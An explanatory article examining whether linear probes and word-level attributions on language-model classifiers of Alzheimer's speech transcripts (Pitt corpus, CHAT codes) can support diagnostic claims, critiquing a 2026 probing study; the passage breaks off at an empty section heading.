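# Can probes and word-level explanations of a clinical language-model classifier justify a diagnosis?

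## How a language model comes to label a transcript with a disease

Researchers have tried to detect Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech more often than any other disease. It is a progressive brain disease that damages memory, thinking and language. Researchers usually start with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and train it further on transcripts of people with and without a diagnosis. The resulting classifier labels each new transcript "Alzheimer's disease" or "control".

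A label alone doesn't explain the diagnosis to a doctor, so researchers add word-level explanations. Some train a probe, a small second model that predicts the diagnosis from the numbers inside the language model. Others use token attribution, which divides the classifier's output among the words of the transcript. Both methods produce a transcript with some words highlighted. Whether a reader can reasonably treat those words as the signs on which the diagnosis rests depends on how the patient's speech is turned into a label and on what the label stands for.

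### From speech to transcript

Much of this research relies on one test, the Cookie Theft task from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination. A person describes a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy on a tipping stool takes cookies from a jar while a woman dries dishes and the sink overflows. Everyone describes the same scene, so speakers differ mostly in how they talk and what they leave out.

Many of the recordings come from the Pitt corpus, which University of Pittsburgh researchers collected at yearly visits. TalkBank, an online archive of spoken language, now distributes the corpus and lists 208 participants with dementia, 104 controls and 85 with an unknown diagnosis. Only the Cookie Theft recordings include both patients and controls.

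A text classifier never receives the recording. Somebody has to type it out first, and the Pitt transcripts follow CHAT, a format with codes for events that ordinary spelling omits. MacWhinney (2026), in *Tools for Analyzing Talk*, the current CHAT manual, defines them. An invented line shows several at once:

`the [/] the boy is taking (..) &-uh <the cake> [//] the cookies and the stool +...`

The code `[/]` marks an exact repetition. The two dots in brackets mark a silent pause (one dot for a shorter pause, three for a very long one), and `&-uh` is a filler. The code `[//]` marks a retracing: the speaker said "the cake", then went back and changed it. The sign `+...` marks an utterance that trails off. Other codes apply to a whole utterance. A transcriber can add `[+ exc]` to exclude an utterance, such as a remark unrelated to the picture, from later analysis.

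All of these involve judgement. MacWhinney concedes that there is "no hard and fast way" to tell trailing off from self-interruption. The conventions have also changed. CHAT once used a bare ampersand for fillers, word fragments and other nonwords alike, and after a global conversion the status of many such items in older transcripts is unclear. The model's input therefore combines the patient's words with a transcriber's decisions about them.

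Researchers then choose which parts of the transcript to use. Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues (2020) kept the participant's speech and dropped the interviewer's in *To BERT or Not To BERT*, an early study using this kind of classifier.

### From transcript to probability

The model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. A common word like "boy" is usually a single token, while a code such as `[//]` becomes one or more tokens of punctuation. The model processes codes in the same way as words.

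The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table it learned in training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list by mixing in information from other tokens, using a mechanism called attention, and transforming the result. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The smaller standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. By the upper layers, the hidden state for "stool" reflects both the word and the surrounding text.

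How much of the surrounding text depends on the type of model. Write h(t, ℓ) for the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ, in a transcript of T tokens. In a BERT-type model every token can draw on the text to its left and to its right:

h(t, ℓ) is computed from h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(T, ℓ−1)

In a Llama-type model, named after Meta's family of text generators, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier text:

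h(t, ℓ) is computed from h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)

In a BERT-type model, the hidden state of the word "cake" in the invented line can reflect that the speaker took the word back. In a Llama-type model it cannot, because the correction comes later. At most, the opening angle bracket just before the word gives a hint that some marked stretch has begun. Only the last token's hidden state in a Llama-type model can draw on the whole transcript.

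The final step turns a hidden state into a probability. With BERT, researchers add a small classification layer on top of the last layer. It usually takes the hidden state h of a marker that opens the text, multiplies its numbers by learned weights w, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

A Llama-type model produces text, so researchers can instead end the input where the answer belongs and train the model to continue with "AD" or "Control". In *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026) did this with three collections of transcripts. The last token's hidden state determines how probable each answer is. In both designs, the more probable answer becomes the label unless the researchers set a different threshold.

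None of this would work without fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on labelled examples of one task. BERT first learned to fill in missing words, and Llama to predict the next one; neither task involves diagnosis. In fine-tuning, the training program runs a transcript through the model and compares the probability p with the label y, which is 1 for Alzheimer's disease and 0 for control. A standard measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

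loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more transcripts, usually going through the whole training set several times. The adjustments normally reach every layer, so fine-tuning changes the hidden states as well as the final answer.

Because nothing in the loss formula refers to a disease, a model can lower the loss equally well by using hesitations, a favourite topic or a transcriber's habits, provided that they correlate with the label in the training data.

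The method produces fairly accurate labels. Balagopalan and colleagues used 156 Cookie Theft descriptions from a research competition called ADReSS, half of them from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from people without it, matched for age and gender. Fine-tuned BERT correctly labelled 83.3% of the 48 speakers held back for testing, and a conventional classifier using ten measured features of speech and language correctly labelled 81.3%. The difference is one person, so it is weaker evidence for BERT over simpler methods than the percentages make it seem.

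### What the label stands for

For the Pitt corpus, the y in the loss formula comes from a research clinic in the 1980s, which *The Natural History of Alzheimer's Disease* (Becker, Boller and colleagues, 1994) describes. Between March 1983 and March 1988, the team enrolled 319 volunteers and initially classified 204 of them as having Alzheimer's disease and 102 as normal elderly controls. To count as a patient, a person needed a history of progressive decline in thinking and daily functioning and an abnormal mental status examination. The team also ran blood tests, a CT scan of the head and a psychiatric interview to exclude people with another condition that could account for the dementia.

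When the study began, there were no agreed research criteria for the diagnosis. The first widely used set appeared in 1984, and it too required no biological marker, as *Circulating Biomarkers for the Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease* notes.

The Pittsburgh clinicians reclassified 16 of the 204 patients during follow-up, including three who turned out to have depression. Of the 50 patients who came to autopsy, 43 (86%) had definite Alzheimer's disease. The other seven included one case of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and three brains with no distinctive pathology. Taking the follow-up into account, Becker and colleagues put the clinicians' accuracy at 91.4%.

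That is a good record for doctors who had no biomarkers, but it covers only patients who died and had an autopsy. No control died during follow-up, so autopsy never tested the "control" label.

The label also distinguishes patients only from healthy volunteers, who were on average nearly eight years younger and had about two more years of schooling. A doctor in a memory clinic usually has to decide whether a person who is plainly struggling has Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, depression or something else, and rarely has to tell Alzheimer's disease from good health.

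Becker and colleagues reported that their battery of cognitive tests separated the patients from the controls almost perfectly. Yet of the 23 patients they eventually excluded from the Alzheimer's group, 15 had met the same test criterion for dementia. The tests could detect dementia well without identifying its cause, and there is little reason to expect more from a short description of a kitchen.

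Meanwhile, the definition of the disease has changed. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) summarises the approach of the work group sponsored by the Alzheimer's Association, which defines the disease by its biology rather than by clinical syndromes and holds that it begins with brain changes while the person has no symptoms. Under the resulting 2024 criteria, one abnormal "Core 1" biomarker result is enough for a diagnosis. *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* lists the tests that qualify: a PET scan that shows amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brain; certain protein ratios in spinal fluid; or a validated blood test, such as one for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau. Since 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared blood tests for Alzheimer's pathology as a diagnostic aid in people who have symptoms.

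The 1980s label and the 2024 definition can classify the same person differently. Someone with abnormal amyloid and flawless speech has Alzheimer's disease by the 2024 criteria but would have been a control in Pittsburgh. Some of the Pitt controls probably fit that description, since Alzheimer's pathology is common in older people without dementia. The autopsies also showed that a patient whose dementia had another cause could keep the Alzheimer's label for years.

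A transcript is evidence of how a person speaks, and it can show impairment of the kind that often comes with dementia. It contains no measurement of amyloid or tau, so any conclusion about them depends on whatever statistical link exists between speech and pathology. When a classifier trained on the Pitt corpus gives a high probability of "Alzheimer's disease", the simplest interpretation is that the transcript is more like those of people whom Pittsburgh clinicians diagnosed in the 1980s than those of healthy volunteers.

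### The measures of accuracy

Accuracy figures have the same meaning, because each measures agreement with a reference label. A result is a true positive (TP) if the classifier and the reference both give "disease", and a true negative (TN) if both give "control". It is a false positive (FP) if the classifier gives "disease" but the reference gives "control", and a false negative (FN) if the reverse is true.

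- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get a positive result: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a negative result: TN / (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP).
- The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

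Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The BERT model of Balagopalan and colleagues had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.81 for Alzheimer's disease on the test speakers.

Positive predictive value is the measure closest to what a patient wants to know, and it is also the one that travels worst. It depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test, and in the ADReSS data exactly half had it, by design. The likelihood ratio keeps the two apart:

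odds of disease after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The formula works for a classifier's label and for a single finding, such as a long pause or a corrected word, which has its own likelihood ratio. Even the likelihood ratio can change from one clinic to another if the patients are more or less ill or the controls more or less healthy.

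### Four claims about a highlighted word

Suppose a classifier labels a transcript "Alzheimer's disease" and the explanation colours the filler `&-uh` deep red. A caption such as "the model detected hesitation, a sign of Alzheimer's disease" could mean any of four things.

1. **The information is present in the model.** The hidden states contain something from which one can predict the diagnostic label, and it shows up at this token.
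2. **The output depends on it.** If that information were different, with everything else held fixed, the classifier's probability would change.
3. **The cue belongs to the disease.** Hesitation of this kind goes with Alzheimer's disease itself, and would still do so with other speakers, another interviewer and another transcriber.
4. **This patient's diagnosis is justified.** Everything known about this one person, the transcript included, makes Alzheimer's disease probable enough to tell them so and to act on it.

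## What a probe shows: information is present in the model

Researchers usually support the claim that diagnostic information is present in a language model by training a probe on the model's hidden states, leaving the model unchanged. The idea comes from linguistics. If a probe can predict from a hidden state whether a sentence is in the past tense, the hidden state must contain something about tense. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), dates the first such studies to about 2015. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to diagnoses.

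### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w·h

The result ŷ is the probe score. A score near 1, the label for Alzheimer's disease, means that the hidden state resembles those of the patients in the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained their probes by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

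(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of training examples. The sum gives the average squared error between label and score. The remaining term penalizes large weights by adding the sum of their squares, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the fit could use huge weights that happen to cancel out on the training examples but give erratic scores on new ones.

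Researchers typically train a separate probe for each layer and compare the accuracies. This shows where in the network the label becomes easy to predict, which may not be where the model uses the information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probe accuracy was 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. Changing the hidden states had the largest effect at layer 5, but probe accuracy was no higher there than at any other layer.

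A probe should be judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples it did not see in training. This measures how well a weighted sum learned from one set of hidden states predicts the labels for another set from the same source. Held-out accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. About 81% of the Pitt transcripts that Jiang and colleagues used carry the Alzheimer's label, so a probe that always answered "Alzheimer's disease" would be right about 81% of the time. Because Pitt participants came back every year, the held-out set should contain different people, not just different transcripts. Otherwise a probe can score well by learning the habits of particular speakers.

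High probe accuracy is also less surprising when the language model is itself a classifier for the same disease. The classifier computes its answer from a weighted sum of the last layer's hidden state, so if its labels are accurate, a linear readout of the diagnosis must exist at that layer. Finding one with a probe mostly confirms that the classifier is accurate. A doctor would like to know which features of the speech carry the information, but that is much harder to learn from a probe.

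### A feature that predicts the label but has no effect

Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1. The number a is 1 if the speaker left the overflowing sink out of the description, and b is 1 if the speaker used many fillers. In the training data, both are 1 for every patient and 0 for every control. The classifier outputs a, so changing b does not affect its output.

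Now train a ridge probe on these hidden states, with half the examples from patients. Every control gets a score of 0, and every patient gets the score s = w_a + w_b, so the objective becomes

½(1 − s)² + λ(w_a² + w_b²)

The error depends only on the sum of the weights. For any given sum, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so ridge sets both to s/2. Minimising over s then gives s = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, each weight is about 0.495.

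| a | b | Classifier output | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.495 |

The probe is perfectly accurate on both training and held-out data as long as a and b agree. When they differ, it gives the same score to two people whom the classifier labels in opposite ways. Anyone reading the probe's weights would conclude that fillers matter as much as omissions, although the classifier's output doesn't depend on fillers.

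The split can be worse than even. If the model stored b as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, ridge could reach the same total with smaller weights by relying more on b. A person with many fillers and no omission would then score about 0.8, and a person with the omission alone about 0.2. The weights depend on how strongly the features correlate with the label and how large their values are, but not on the classifier's output, which the ridge objective doesn't include.

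*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found something similar in a real model, using a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many separate features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how much the model's output depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large set of features that ranked high only on the match with the probe, and 1% for random features.

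### More dimensions than patients

Clinical datasets are small, which makes all this worse. A hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Jiang and colleagues probed, has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe has 2,048 weights to set. Their Pitt training set had 1,041 examples. An exact fit requires the weights to satisfy one equation per example:

w·h₁ = y₁, w·h₂ = y₂, …, w·h_N = y_N

With more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any set of labels, provided that no hidden state is an exact weighted sum of the others. Even if we assigned the 1,041 diagnoses at random, we could find weights that reproduce all of them. The ridge penalty prevents an exact fit, but with a small λ the probe can come very close. High accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the model contains information about the diagnosis.

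Held-out accuracy exposes the coin-toss case, since random labels can't be predicted for new people, but it doesn't show which weights are right. With 2,048 unknowns and 1,041 equations, at least 1,007 dimensions remain free, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and the penalty picks the smallest. A different sample of patients could produce quite different weights, and so different scores for individual words, with little change in overall accuracy. Small samples also contain fewer people who have the real sign without the accidental one, or the reverse, and only those cases can distinguish a from b.

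The held-out set is usually small as well. The ADReSS test set has 48 speakers, so each one shifts the accuracy by about two percentage points. If researchers try all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B on such a set and report the best result, that result will be partly due to chance. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on one held-out set and measuring accuracy on another.

Ridge regression always produces probe weights that are a weighted sum of the training hidden states, w = Σ cᵢhᵢ. The probe score of a new hidden state h is then Σ cᵢ(hᵢ·h), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed found that they could rebuild probe directions from as few as 10 hidden states without losing performance. They also warn that linear probes can exploit accidental correlations. If ten transcripts are enough to define an "Alzheimer's direction",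 a high score may mean little more than that the speaker resembles some of those ten people, including in dialect and schooling.

### Comparing a probe with random labels

How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the hidden states, and how much from the probe's own ability to memorise? Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. Their main task was to predict the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so that "stool" might count as a verb throughout. A probe can solve this task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined

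selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss on the real task.

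These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, though they still memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on random tags. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was more accurate only because it made the word easier for the probe to identify.

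*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks imitate linguistic tasks poorly because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it keeps a single tag in the control task. A more practical problem for diagnosis is that the label belongs to a whole transcript rather than a word, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to labels of that kind.

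In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when researchers inserted them into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). In the two models tested, the real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 and 0.263, so they had detected something besides position.

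The same method would work for transcripts. The Pittsburgh patients were older than the controls and had less schooling, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting age or education in the way people talk. Researchers could shuffle the diagnoses among people of similar age and schooling, train a control probe on the shuffled labels, and see how much better a probe trained on the real diagnoses does.

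### Information that the task did not require

Even if a probe passes such a test, the model may not need the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task designed so that one property of the text was useless.

The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a model judge them. The researchers trained one set of models on the selected pairs and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then trained probes to tell past from present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for models trained only on past tense and 82.9% for models trained on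 both, where guessing would give 50%. Results were much the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

Much of the explanation is that the models started from word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same type of network, trained on the full collection. Even then, accuracy was about the same whether or not the task involved tense.

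A further experiment used no natural language. The models received pairs of letter strings and had to judge whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states retained less of this information but did the task equally well.

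These networks were simpler and older than BERT, but the main finding probably applies even more strongly to a clinical classifier, because it starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about language before any training on patient data. If a probe can read sentence length or hesitation from a fine-tuned model, the first check is whether it could do so before fine-tuning. But Leask and Al Moubayed show that a probe trained on the original model sometimes does poorly on the fine-tuned one partly because fine-tuning has applied a simple transformation to the hidden states, so the information may still be there in a slightly different form.

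### When counting words works better

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) is the most instructive medical example so far, though it studies medical claims rather than patients. It tested whether language models represent how well the evidence supports a claim. The study used 20,611 claims with one of four evidence grades, from high to very low, and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in 22 models. It chose which layer to probe on one held-out set and measured performance on another.

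The probes predicted the grade better than chance in every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Probes trained on shuffled grades stayed near chance. When asked directly for the grade, the models did no better than guessing. The models therefore contain information about the strength of the evidence that their answers don't reflect.

A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9. Adding the hidden states to these counts made the result worse. When the probes were trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, their AUROC fell to 52.0. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the probes had mostly picked up the vocabulary typical of particular sources and topics. They did detect more than sentence length, cautious phrasing or rare words, since they beat a classifier based on those three features by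 11.3 points.

The study also contains a real case of two features that coincide. In the full collection, claims with strong evidence tended to be true, so the probe's direction for evidence strength predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 84.2. On a subset built so that evidence strength and truth were unrelated, the AUROC dropped to 50.4, so the apparent link came entirely from how the claims were collected. Moving the hidden states along the evidence-strength direction also did not reliably change how certain the models sounded.

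For Alzheimer's transcripts, a natural baseline for the probe is a classifier that counts the words and CHAT markers. If it does as well as the probe, the probe has shown only that the hidden states retain some of the information that could be counted directly in the text. There is some reason to expect the two to perform similarly, because in the ADReSS data the classifier with ten measured features came within one speaker of matching fine-tuned BERT.

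### Looking for what a model lacks

Probes can also point to missing information. Balagopalan and Novikova (2020), in *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features*, used them this way on a BERT model fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease. They split 473 picture descriptions from DementiaBank, the TalkBank collection that includes the Pitt corpus, into 5,103 utterances and labeled each with its speaker's diagnosis. Then they trained small neural networks to predict five properties of a sentence from the hidden state of the text's opening marker at each layer.

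| Property | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 92.8% | 3 |
| Whether neighbouring words have changed places | 85.4% | 12 |
| The main phrases that make up the sentence | 80.9% | 7 |
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 36.1% | 6 |
| Whether a given word is present | 22.5% | 4 |

Balagopalan and Novikova concluded that the model represented grammatical depth and specific words poorly. Earlier research had linked both to Alzheimer's disease, because patients structure sentences differently and mention fewer of the informative items in the picture. So they added 117 measures of grammar and two measures of informative words such as "cookie" and "faucet". Accuracy per utterance rose from 71% for BERT alone to 76% for the combination.

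The accuracies in the table are hard to compare because the paper gives no chance level for any of the tasks. It describes the last task as a yes-or-no question, for which guessing would give about 50%. An accuracy of 22.5% makes sense only if the probe had to choose among many words, and in that case it might be far better than chance. The low accuracy could therefore reflect a harder task rather than a gap in the model.

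Nearly all of the improvement came from classifying controls more accurately. Specificity rose from 0.79 to 0.86, while sensitivity went from 0.62 to 0.63. The study also did not try adding features that BERT already represented well, so its results cannot show whether the probes picked the right features or whether almost any extra measurements would have helped.

### The case for probes

Still, the researchers used their probes sensibly, as a source of an idea that they then tested on the classifier. This is probably the best use of the method. It also takes little computation, because the language model has to process each transcript only once. Researchers can then store the hidden states and quickly fit a ridge probe for every layer on an ordinary computer.

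A linear probe also tests whether information is easy to extract, since much of what a transcript contains is not. The probe succeeds only if a simple weighted sum can recover the information from a hidden state. Later layers begin their own computations with weighted sums, so a well-controlled positive result shows that they can easily extract it too. Ravichander and colleagues consider a negative result potentially more informative than a positive one. A negative result is most informative when the probe was flexible enough to find the information and had enough training data.

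Sometimes prediction is all that anyone wants. The probes of Tayebi Arasteh could flag weakly supported medical claims with a median AUROC of 69.2, which is useful whether or not the models rely on the same signal. (A plain text classifier did about as well, which rather undercuts the case for using hidden states.)

There is also evidence that probes are a useful first step in finding what causes a model's output. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, features that mattered to both the probe and the model had far more effect on the output than random ones. The researchers found considerably more of the features that changed the model's behaviour when they combined the probe's direction with data on how active each feature was. They needed an intervention to distinguish these features from ones that mattered only to the probe, and the same is true for a clinical classifier. If a probe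 scores `&-uh` highly in patients' transcripts, researchers can delete the fillers and check whether the classifier's predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease changes.

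## The 2026 study that scored each word of Alzheimer's transcripts with a probe

Jiang and colleagues posted the first version of their study of Alzheimer's transcripts in January 2026 and later revised it substantially. They trained a probe on whole transcripts, as in the studies above, but then used it to score each word and CHAT marker individually. They used those scores to draw conclusions about what the classifier relies on. The conclusions may be right, but they depend on several assumptions that the study mostly didn't test.

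### The classifier

The study probed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights. It compared this model with Qwen2.5, a similar model from Alibaba; BERT; and T5, a Google model that turns one text into another.

The revised version covers three collections of transcripts. The Pitt corpus has 1,044 transcripts labelled Alzheimer's disease but only 247 labelled control. The Carolina Conversations Collection (CCC) is much smaller and consists of longer conversational interviews about health. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, a related study that shares an author with this one, used 57 CCC transcripts from people with dementia and 48 from controls. The third collection is called ADRC, the usual abbreviation for Alzheimer's Disease Research Center.

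Pitt's classes are uneven enough that a model can get a fairly low loss by favouring the more common label, so Jiang and colleagues tried several alternatives to plain cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is a constant. Examples the model already gets right count for little, so training concentrates on the hard ones. Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme numbers, which discourages overconfidence. They also tried adding a contrastive term, which lowers the loss when transcripts with the same label have similar hidden states.

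They reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results from the first version. The specificities in the last column follow from the other figures by arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 0.758 | 0.405 | 0.528 | about 56% |
| Llama, focal loss | 84.2% | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.902 | about 51% |
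| Llama, label smoothing | 85.3% | 0.855 | 0.975 | 0.911 | about 44% |
| Llama, cross-entropy | 86.8% | 0.881 | 0.960 | 0.919 | about 56% |
| Llama, cross-entropy with contrastive term | 77.2% | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0% |
| T5 | 90.3% | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.937 | about 80% |
| BERT | 91.5% | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 | about 81% |

The contrastive model labelled every transcript "Alzheimer's disease". It still got an F1 of about 0.87 because 77% of the test transcripts carried that label, so the label-smoothing model's 0.911 is less impressive than it looks. The label-smoothing model, whose hidden states Jiang and colleagues went on to probe, labelled more than half of the controls as patients.

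BERT made far fewer mistakes on controls and would have been a better model for studying how a classifier tells the two groups apart. Jiang and colleagues had a different but reasonable aim. They chose Llama to see how well a text-generating model could do this task.

In the revised version, Llama's F1 is 0.79 on Pitt and 0.84 on CCC. The Pitt figure is probably an average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it can't be compared directly with the scores in the table. A model that always answered "Alzheimer's disease" would get an F1 of about 0.89 for that class alone.

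### From one score per transcript to one score per word

Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer, using the hidden state of the last token in every transcript. Most measures of the probe's performance improved with depth. Of the 16 layers, they picked layer 14 in the first version and layer 15 in the revised one.

They then applied the chosen weights w to every token of new transcripts. With layer 14, the score of token t is

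s(t) = w·h(t, 14)

To see what fine-tuning had changed, they ran the same transcript through the original Llama as well and subtracted:

Δ(t) = w·h_tuned(t, 14) − w·h_original(t, 14)

Both terms use the same w, which comes from the fine-tuned model. In the illustrations, a token gets a colour if its score changed by more than 0.02, and a stronger colour means a larger change.

The average score rose after fine-tuning. Tokens from patients' transcripts scored higher than those from controls' transcripts both before and after fine-tuning. Scores changed most for CHAT markers and certain content words. The revised version illustrates this with two transcripts.

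Two transcripts illustrate the method's output but are too few to establish which words generally score highly. A word may score highly in one transcript because the sentence around it is odd. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked words by a different method, they averaged over five training runs and kept only words that occurred at least 10 times and in at least five transcripts on average.

In the first version, Jiang and colleagues also compiled a list of markers by hand from what the probe had highlighted. Its ten search patterns cover repetitions, retracings, pauses, unintelligible words, several kinds of bracket, fillers such as `&-uh`, and sounds such as sighs. One pattern matches anything in square brackets, so the list is not a ranking of the highest-scoring markers.

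The study also describes some CHAT transcription codes incorrectly. It groups `[+ exc]` under "Grammatical/exclamation", but the code marks an utterance for later analysts to exclude. It says angle brackets mark uncertain or omitted words, but they enclose the words to which the next code applies. A doctor who read a highlighted `[+ exc]` as an exclamation would learn something false about the patient, even if the score were accurate.

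### What the scores are supposed to mean

In the method section of the first version, Jiang and colleagues take a token's value to mean only that the model's internal state at that point aligns with the probe's direction, not that "this token is AD-related". They add that the model need not have learned any concept of Alzheimer's disease. In the limitations, they say that explainability and error analysis need further work.

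The abstract of the same version draws a much stronger conclusion from the changed scores, namely that these words and markers "assume a crucial role in the model's improved detection performance". The revision presents the token scores as evidence about what drives the classifier.

The cautious reading needs almost no assumptions, since it just restates how they computed the score. To get from there to "these words drive the classifier's diagnosis", five things have to be true:

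1. The probe's direction tracks the disease, and not the corpus or the speaking task.
2. A direction learned at the last token has the same meaning at every other token.
3. A token's score reflects that word, and not the text before it.
4. The classifier's output depends on the direction.
5. A change in score after fine-tuning shows what improved detection.

### Whether the direction tracks the disease

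A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of transcripts. In the Pitt corpus, one such difference is the task. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) count only 309 patient samples and 243 control samples of the Cookie Theft task in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, and controls did none of the other three tasks. Most of the 1,044 patient transcripts therefore probably come from tasks that no control did. A probe could classify many of them correctly by detecting that the speaker is retelling a story or listing words.

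Words typical of story recall would then score highly along the direction. Jiang and colleagues could test this by training the probe only on Cookie Theft transcripts and checking whether the same words stand out. They could also train it on Pitt and apply it to CCC, where people talk about their health. The revised version examines how well the classifier transfers between corpora, but a classifier can transfer well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the direction.

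Restricting the data to one task would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested their models on the Cookie Theft descriptions of ADReSS, and the words that pushed their main model most strongly towards "dementia" still included "reach" and "cookies", along with general words such as "something" and "well". The picture shows a boy reaching for cookies, so it's hard to see how the word "reach" would indicate Alzheimer's disease.

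### Whether the direction means the same at every token

The probe was trained only on last tokens. At that position the model has processed the whole transcript and is about to give its answer, whereas in the middle of a sentence it is mostly preparing to predict the next word. This training doesn't ensure that the probe's weighted sum measures the same thing in both places.

An invented example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that every patient's transcript has 100 tokens and every control's has 150, and that one number in the hidden state counts the tokens so far, n. At the last token, n equals the length of the transcript, so it predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A probe that uses only this number could learn

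score = 3 − n/50

which gives 1 for every patient and 0 for every control. Now apply it to the other tokens. The tenth token gets 2.8 in every transcript, whoever is speaking and whatever the word is. The hundredth gets 1. A reader who looked at the coloured transcript would see strong signs of Alzheimer's disease in the opening words of perfectly healthy people.

The averages would still seem to support word-level scores. Across a whole transcript, the mean score is about 1.99 for patients and 1.49 for controls, because controls keep talking into the low-scoring region. So the finding that patients' tokens score higher on average can arise even when the words have no effect on the scores.

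Real hidden states are more complicated than a counter, and subtracting the original model's score would remove the effect if both models counted tokens in the same way. The example only shows that good performance at the last token is no evidence of good performance at other tokens. One could check this assumption directly by cutting transcripts off at various points, applying the probe to the hidden state there, and measuring how well it separates patients from controls who have spoken the same number of tokens. Good separation at most points would make the assumption much more plausible.

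### Whether the score belongs to the word

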